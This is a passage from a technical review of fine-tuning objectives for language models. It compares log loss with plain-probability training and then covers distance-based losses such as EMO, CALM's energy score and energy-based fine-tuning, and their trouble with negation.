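Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the model already predicts text in the subject. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in most of the puzzle runs. When a model predicts a subject well, a training token with low probability is often a mistake or an arbitrary choice of words, and ignoring it does little harm. When it predicts the subject very poorly, almost every token has low probability, so the model has to learn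 from those tokens. But at a probability of 0.01, the gradient from plain probability is only a hundredth of the gradient from log loss.

Fine-tuning on plain probability made the puzzle models worse, whereas a weak training signal alone would have left them roughly unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B's score for similarity between its answer and the right word fell from 44.9 to 10.2 with plain probability and rose to 82.5 with log loss. A possible reason is that the averaged gradient of plain probability favours tokens that are both common in the answers and already likely under the model. A model trained this way could settle on a few frequent letters whatever the picture shows.

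Varying $a$ showed the same pattern. In mathematics, accuracy rose until $a$ was near 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell quickly as $a$ increased. Results on other tasks mostly followed the pattern too. In seven languages with little training data, including Wolof and Zulu, log loss beat plain probability by 4.6 points with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 2.9 points with Qwen2.5-7B. On programming tasks, a Qwen model specialised in code scored 77.8% with plain probability and 74.7% with log loss.

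For general instructions, a judge preferred the plain-probability model's answers 41% of the time when the models had 3 billion parameters, 50% with 7 billion and 58% with 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute this trend to model size alone, but they also lowered the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the smallest model to $10^{-6}$ for the largest.

The paper supports its account with a theorem about the very start of training. Under the theorem, training on plain probability improves a strong model faster than log loss does, and the order reverses for a weak one. The theorem measures improvement by the probability that one sampled token is right, which is again the linear score. The proof for strong models also requires enough wrong labels. On correctly labeled tokens, log loss improves even a strong model faster.

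Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on multiple-choice science questions. With clean labels, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.0% with log loss and 93.4% with plain probability. After they corrupted a small share of the labels, the scores were 27.0% and 91.6%. Plain probability can thus be robust to wrong labels, but the large drop under log loss is puzzling. If only a few labels are wrong, the right answer is still the most probable one, and a model at the minimum of log loss would still choose it. A score close to chance suggests that something went wrong in the optimisation.

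### Less noise or sharper sampling

Plain probability could help in mathematics for a different reason. Li and colleagues sampled the math benchmark answers at a temperature of 1, so the model could pick an unlikely token at any step. Training on plain probability reduces that risk because the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the most likely token. In medicine and the puzzles, they always picked the most likely token, so a sharper distribution would help much less.

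An experiment by Li and colleagues favours this explanation. They trained only on the 10% of tokens to which the base model gave the highest probability, and every loss they tried on those tokens did better than log loss on all tokens. A model can hardly learn new mathematics from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, but it can become more consistent.

For the other result, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 problems and kept about 140,000 answers that passed an automatic check. Fine-tuning on these answers gave an average score of 24.0% with log loss and 35.4% with dynamic fine-tuning. The answers were correct and in the model's own style, so wrong answers and unfamiliar wording can't explain much of the gap.

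Running the log-loss models at a lower temperature would show how much of the advantage remains. Neither study includes this test in its main comparisons.

### A target that moves with the model

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, a paper from June 2026, describe such losses by the forecast toward which they push. With a target distribution $Q$, the gradient of log loss for token $k$ is $p_k - Q_k$. Any other loss with gradient $g_k$ therefore acts, at that moment, like log loss with the target

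$$Q_k = p_k - g_k$$

For ordinary log loss, the target is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the rest. For plain probability it is

$$Q_y = 2p_y - p_y^2, \qquad Q_k = (1 - p_y)\,p_k \quad \text{for every other token}$$

The target is a weighted average of the observed token, with weight $p_y$, and the model's current forecast, with weight $1 - p_y$. If the model gives the observed token a probability $p_y$ of 0.9, the target probability for that token is 0.99. At 0.5 the target is 0.75, and at 0.01 it is only 0.0199. Because the target changes with the model's forecast, it describes the next training step and not where training ends.

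A weakness of plain probability is that it treats a low probability the same way whether the observed token is noise or the model lacks knowledge that fine-tuning should supply. Xie and colleagues therefore replace the model's own forecast in the blend with a mixture of that forecast and a teacher model's. This gave the best average in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested, but in one they sampled from the new model at a temperature of 0.7 and from the log-loss model at 1.

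Their baselines also complicate the account based on prior knowledge. These are the averages for two models on two sets of mathematics solutions:

| Model | Training data | Log loss | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 16.72 | 32.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 23.88 | 37.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | OpenR1 | 19.71 | 39.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenR1 | 40.55 | 32.20 |

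In the last row, the stronger model scores eight points higher when fine-tuned with log loss, in a subject it knows well. The OpenR1 solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, but Xie and colleagues kept only those shorter than 3,072 tokens.

In medicine, where Xie and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, the two losses no longer tied. Plain probability led by 3.5 points with LLaMA-3.2-3B and by 7.1 with Qwen2.5-7B, as the sharpness explanation would predict. But log loss led by 8.8 points with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a result that sharpness alone can't explain. Li and colleagues had used a lower learning rate for that model.

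### Long reasoning traces

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether the length of the solutions matters. They fine-tuned four models on three sets of mathematics solutions, with average lengths of 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The longest solutions came from Qwen3-4B in "thinking" mode and are full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

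Fine-tuning on plain probability did better than log loss on the short solutions. On the long ones, accuracy dropped steeply with plain probability but kept improving with log loss, which reached the best results overall. The sampling temperature was 1 throughout, so sharper forecasts didn't help here. The two sets differ in more than length, since they come from different sources and the models were trained on the short solutions once and the long ones three times.

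Yu and colleagues argue that surprising tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, but that in long ones they are often turning points, where the writer doubts a step or tries another method. Fine-tuning on plain probability barely trains the model on these surprising tokens. Wrong answers did little damage under either loss. Models trained only on solutions with a wrong final answer kept 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones.

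The length of the models' own answers fits this explanation. After training on the long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote more than 20,000 tokens on average with plain probability, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 respectively with log loss. Dropping the less likely option could produce these longer answers. Suppose a solution has a 5% chance of ending after each paragraph, and the model can't predict which paragraph is the last. A model that gives stopping its true 5% probability stops after 20 paragraphs on average, but the model with the best plain-probability score never stops, because continuing is always more likely.

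### What average accuracy leaves open

None of the four studies reports Pass@N or a measure of diversity among its main results. In mathematics, they all report the average accuracy of 16 sampled answers. This measures single-answer accuracy, which is a linear score like the training objective being evaluated.

The best average accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath are close to 37%. With an average of 37%, 16 attempts per problem could solve 99.9% of the problems if the model has the same chance of solving each one, but only 37% if it always solves the same ones.

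The mathematics of the loss suggests that training on plain probability moves a model toward the second case, because it removes valid alternatives and so worsens the model's coverage profile. But it also removes probability from invalid tokens, which improves coverage of long answers. The published averages are not enough to tell which effect is larger, or whether a model fine-tuned this way is a better or worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Each group has already sampled 16 answers per problem, which is enough to calculate Pass@16.

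## Training on distance between meanings

If the next word in a text is "glad", most readers would consider "happy" a closer guess than "galaxy", but nobody has a table of the distances between all pairs of words. Distance-sensitive losses for text therefore usually use distances between the internal vectors of a pretrained neural network. Researchers have measured these distances between single tokens, between vectors that each represent several tokens, and between whole completions.

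### Distances from the output layer

In a language model's output layer, tokens that follow similar texts come to have similar vectors, or embeddings, as neighbouring bins did in Chronos. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, used this resemblance as a measure of meaning. Their distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the cosine distance between the embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$,

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

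which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The embeddings come from a model trained on log loss and stay fixed.

EMO stands for earth mover distance optimisation. Finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution over a whole vocabulary into another takes far too long to do at every token. EMO uses a simple plan instead, which sends each token's probability to all tokens in proportion to the target distribution $q$. The cost of this plan, $\sum_i\sum_j p_i q_j C_{ij}$, is an upper bound on the true earth mover's distance. In ordinary training the target is the single observed token $y$, so all the probability has to go to one place and the bound is exact:

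$$D = \sum_k p_k C_{ky}$$

This is the Wasserstein loss that Chernov applied to Chronos, with cosine distance in place of distance between numbers. Its derivative with respect to token $k$'s logit is $p_k(C_{ky} - D)$. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of every token whose distance from $y$ is less than the forecast's average, $D$, and lowers the others. When the next token is "glad", this loss can raise the logit of "happy", whereas log loss lowers it along with that of "galaxy".

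The loss is linear in the forecast, so on its own it favours certainty, like any average distance to a single observation. Suppose the news makes a character "delighted" 45% of the time, "surprised" 15% and "angry" 40%. Let "surprised" lie at a distance of 0.4 from each of the others, which are 0.9 apart:

| Forecast | Expected distance |
|---|---|
| Honest: 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.426 |
| Certain of "delighted" | 0.42 |
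| Certain of "surprised" | 0.34 |
| Certain of "angry" | 0.465 |

The best forecast is the central word, although it is the least common of the three. Ren and colleagues point out that their bound favours a single token when the target is a spread-out distribution, and they offer a corrected version,

$$\sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i\rvert \sum_j C_{ij}\, q_j$$

However, this reduces to the original loss when the target is a single observed token. The correction helps only when the target is a distribution, such as a teacher model's prediction.

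In practice, log loss keeps the forecast from collapsing onto one word. EMO averages the two losses after rescaling the distance term to the same numerical value as the log loss. If the scale is set from the average losses in this one context, training settles at 0.45 for "delighted", 0.19 for "surprised" and 0.36 for "angry". The central word gains a little probability, but all three words keep some.

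Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT-125M on six collections of text and sampled from the models without truncation. EMO scored higher than log loss on MAUVE in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.2 points out of 100 for GPT-2 and 4.3 for OPT. They also trained GPT-2 on text generated by a larger GPT-2, so that they could use the larger model to evaluate the results. The table includes MixCE, a loss that ignores distance and weights each token's log loss more heavily when the token is more probable.

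| | Log loss | MixCE | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's perplexity on the larger model's text | 70.1 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Larger model's perplexity on the generated text | 114.5 | 79.5 | 55.9 |
| MAUVE | 77.5 | 78.4 | 83.4 |

As with the Brier score in translation, the generated text improved while log loss got worse. A perfect copy of the larger model would have about the same perplexity in the first two rows. That perplexity would be at most 70.1, because no model predicts the larger model's text better than the larger model itself. The log-loss model's text was therefore much too random, while EMO's may have been about right or already too predictable. These comparisons all used plain sampling, so a lower temperature might have given the log-loss model some of the same benefit.

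MixCE doesn't use distance, yet it achieved about 60% of EMO's reduction in the second row, though little of EMO's gain in MAUVE. It also achieved more than half of EMO's gain in accuracy when Ren and colleagues trained LLaMA models further on Wikipedia articles and tested them on eight language tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 77.9% with log loss, 80.1% with MixCE and 81.7% with EMO. The study did not test EMO with shuffled embeddings. A similar kind of control preserved much of the gain in the experiments on numbers.

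### Synonyms and broader terms

A cruder measure of distance counts some words as equivalent and all others as wrong. In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) gave each noun in their training sentences a set of synonyms or broader terms, from either the dictionary WordNet or a language model given the sentence. They then trained Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences at a time from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and news abstracts.

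One of their methods copies each sentence with the alternative nouns filled in and trains on the copies with ordinary log loss. The other changes the loss. If $A$ is the set of acceptable nouns, the model minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} \ln p_k$$

This is log loss with the target probability spread across a set of synonyms, much as DIST2Loss spreads it across digits. It rewards the model for giving every word in the set the same probability, even words people rarely use, rather than only reducing the penalty for predicting a synonym.

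Training on the copies gave mixed results. When both training and test text came from the news, perplexity was 39 with broader terms suggested by the language model and 37 with ordinary training on repeated sentences. When the training text combined all three sources, perplexity on news was 34 with the copies and 36 with ordinary training. Models trained with the changed loss and broader terms, on either news or the combined text, did far worse on news, with perplexities between 149 and 399. In theory, both methods train the model towards much the same forecast for the noun, so the large gap probably comes from how the researchers implemented or optimised the loss.

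After fine-tuning on seven classification tasks, the best concept-trained model beat the best ordinarily trained one on five, tied on one and lost on one. But the best concept-trained result came from 32 runs and the best ordinary result from only eight, so the concept-trained one would likely be higher even if the methods were equally good.

### Four tokens in one vector

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* introduces CALM, a language model that predicts the next vector instead of the next token. An encoder turns each group of tokens, usually four, into a vector of 128 numbers, and a decoder turns the vector back into tokens. With groups of four, CALM needs a quarter as many steps to write a text as a model that predicts one token at a time.

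A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover four tokens with over 99.9% accuracy, but the researchers found such compact vectors practically useless for language modelling because a tiny error in the predicted vector could make it decode to unrelated words. They therefore trained the encoder and decoder with noise. The encoder maps each group of tokens to a distribution of vectors, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each number. The researchers also hid 15% of the input tokens and 15% of the vector's entries. With 128 numbers per vector, the decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of tokens, and nearby vectors usually decoded to the same text.

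CALM can't use log loss for its predictions. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{18}$ possible groups of four, far too many for a softmax. CALM instead combines the network's summary of the text with random noise to produce a vector. As in the global weather models, this gives samples but no usable density. CALM trains on the energy score, with $N = 8$ vectors $x_n$ from the model and $M = 100$ vectors $y_m$ from the encoder's cloud for the real text:

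$$\frac{2}{NM}\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \lVert x_n - y_m\rVert - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n \ne k}\lVert x_n - x_k\rVert$$

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the fair energy score that the weather models use. Unlike EMO's distance term, it rewards spread, so it is strictly proper and the distances don't change which forecast is best.

The exponent on the distances matters. With squared distances, the energy score depends only on the average of the model's vectors:

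$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}X - y\rVert^2$$

The model could then minimise its loss by always producing the average vector, which might not decode to anything sensible. In the experiment, quality fell from 4.70 to zero when the exponent rose from 1 to 2. Exponents between 1 and 2 worked slightly worse than 1, and training failed with an exponent of 0.75.

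The researchers measure quality with BrierLM. The energy loss can't be used to compare models, because its size depends on how the encoder arranges its vectors. BrierLM is the geometric mean of scores for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, multiplied by 100. These scores count only exact matches, so distance plays no part in the evaluation.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute ($10^{20}$ operations) | Compute per generated token ($10^8$ operations) | BrierLM |
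|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM's advantage is clearest in the compute needed to generate text. Interpolating between the ordinary Transformers' scores, one that used as much compute per token as CALM XL would score about 7.6, well below CALM XL's 8.53. One with the same training compute as CALM XL would score about 8.55, so CALM XL only about matches it. CALM L does slightly better than an ordinary Transformer with the same training compute.

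None of this advantage seems to come from the distance-sensitive loss. When each vector represented a single token, CALM needed more compute than an ordinary Transformer and scored worse. It had the advantage only when it produced four tokens per step.

The vectors also carry less meaning than one might expect, because the researchers designed them mainly to reconstruct text accurately. The researchers suggest that a future encoder should place texts with similar meanings close together. Feeding the predicted vector straight back into the network lowered BrierLM from 4.70 to 3.25, so CALM decodes each vector to tokens before the next step. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) uses vector prediction only as an extra training signal, and its model still generates one token at a time.

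### Matching whole completions

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduces energy-based fine-tuning, which uses a loss on completions that the model itself writes.

The method starts by making a frozen copy of the model. When the copy reads a prompt $c$ followed by a completion $y$, its internal signals at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form a vector of features, $\phi(y)$. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's completions and those of real ones:

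$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p}\,\phi(\hat y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,\phi(y)\right\rVert^2$$

The training data usually has only one real completion per prompt. Using that completion's features in place of the average over real completions adds an amount to the expected loss that doesn't depend on the model, so the gradient is still right on average.

If each completion is a single token and the features are a list of zeros with a one at that token, this loss is the excess Brier loss. With other features, it is the energy score with squared distances, the version that failed in CALM. Here the model can't output an average vector because it has to write text, but two different distributions over texts can still have the same average features.

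The loss is strictly proper only if the average features determine the whole distribution. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that their features come close to doing this. But a few thousand averages cannot fully determine the distribution, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{36}$ completions of eight tokens, each with its own probability. The loss may still distinguish between the distributions that a network is likely to produce.

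The sampling step has no useful gradient, so the method uses reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ completions of eight tokens, typically four of them. Completion $j$ receives the reward

$$2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

and training makes completions with higher rewards more likely. The first term rewards similarity to the real completion. The second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts, and so does the job of the spread term in the CRPS. When Jelassi and colleagues halved or removed this penalty and used no log loss, the log loss on held-out text diverged. With the full penalty it kept falling.

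The method whitens the features before computing the rewards, rescaling them so that a few strong directions don't dominate. With only four completions and thousands of features, whitening puts the feature vectors of any two different completions at right angles. The second term then just counts duplicates, like the term in BrierLM that checks whether two samples are identical. Distance still affects the first term, unless one of the four completions matches the real one exactly, in which case it gets all the credit.

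The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The comparison includes reinforcement learning with a reward for passing unit tests. The figures are the best that each method reached:

| | Log loss on held-out solutions | Feature loss | Problems solved, most likely answer | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
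| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on tests | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Energy-based fine-tuning solved slightly more problems than reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests, even though it ran no tests during training. Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, also rose, which suggests that the method didn't gain accuracy by giving up alternative solutions. When trained on raw code without questions or tests, it solved 54.8% of problems, against 50.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, with almost the same log loss. In translation with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its log loss was 1.67, against 1.78 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.45 for reinforcement learning, and translation quality improved slightly.

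It is surprising that energy-based fine-tuning reached a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises log loss directly. Energy-based fine-tuning usually includes a small amount of log loss in its objective, which explains part of the result, but even without it the model reached a log loss of about 0.25 on the programming data. Jelassi and colleagues note that, when a model is already close to the data, their whitened loss approximates log loss over whole completions. That explains why log loss should fall, but not why it should fall further than under direct training. Minimising another loss cannot give a lower log loss than fully minimising log loss itself, so ordinary fine-tuning must have overfitted or stopped short of the best model. Energy-based fine-tuning also uses more computation per update, since it has to generate and process several completions.

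Meaning mattered less than the method's design suggests. Replacing the frozen copy's trained weights with random ones hurt results only modestly. A network with random weights has not been trained to represent meaning, but it still gives different texts different features. Using a 7-billion-parameter model for the features made little difference, and removing the whitening hurt results more than using random weights did.

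### When opposites lie close together

A loss based on distances between a network's vectors can't distinguish meanings that the vectors don't separate. This could be a problem for opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe". The embeddings in an output layer reflect which texts each token follows, and these two words can follow almost the same text, so their embeddings may lie close together.

Sentence embeddings clearly show this problem. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a widely used type of embedding model gave a sentence a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a paraphrase that people had rated almost identical in meaning, and 0.94 with the sentence's negation. A loss based on this model's cosine distance would be 0.18 for the correct paraphrase and only 0.06 for the contradiction. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP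 with Prompting* (2025) also found that a reference answer and its negation stayed very close.

The vectors may encode negation but change only slightly because of it. *Similarity Is Not Logic*, a 2026 study of models that match images with text, found that adding "not" moved a phrase's vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The study therefore attributes the failure on negation to how the vectors are compared, not to the encoder. If two vectors of equal length differ by 31% of that length, their cosine distance is only $0.31^2/2$, or about 0.05. Further training on sets of contrasting sentences can increase the separation, as in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025).

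Suppose the text always says "safe", and a model gives "safe" and "unsafe" a probability of one half each. The log loss is 0.693, and it would be the same for any other wrong word. If the cosine distance between the two words is 0.06, EMO's distance term is 0.03, compared with 0.5 for a word at right angles to "safe". The unwhitened feature loss gives the same two figures if the vectors have length 1. Both losses are still lowest at the right answer, but they push the model only weakly towards it. Whitening restores much of that pressure, as does the log loss that EMO always includes. CALM has less of this problem because its decoder has to tell "safe" from "unsafe" even after noise has blurred their vectors.

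There is little evidence on whether models trained this way confuse opposites more often. The evaluations of EMO, CALM and energy-based fine-tuning don't measure it, and the results above concern sentence encoders, whose vectors may behave differently from a language model's internal signals. The programming results are mildly reassuring, since the fine-tuned model's programs passed more tests and reversing a condition usually breaks a program.

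The concept-trained models show a related problem more directly, by spreading probability over words that change the fact being stated. For the sentence "This word has appeared in 53", ordinary training put the most probability on forms of "articles", while concept training spread it over "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases". Appearing in 53 articles is a different fact from appearing in 53 episodes, though Iyer and colleagues present the spread as a broader grasp of meaning. Their synonyms for "cake" also include "pie". They warn that overly broad concepts could also reinforce stereotypes.

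Translation would be a good place to test for confused opposites, because anyone can check a missing "not" against the source sentence.
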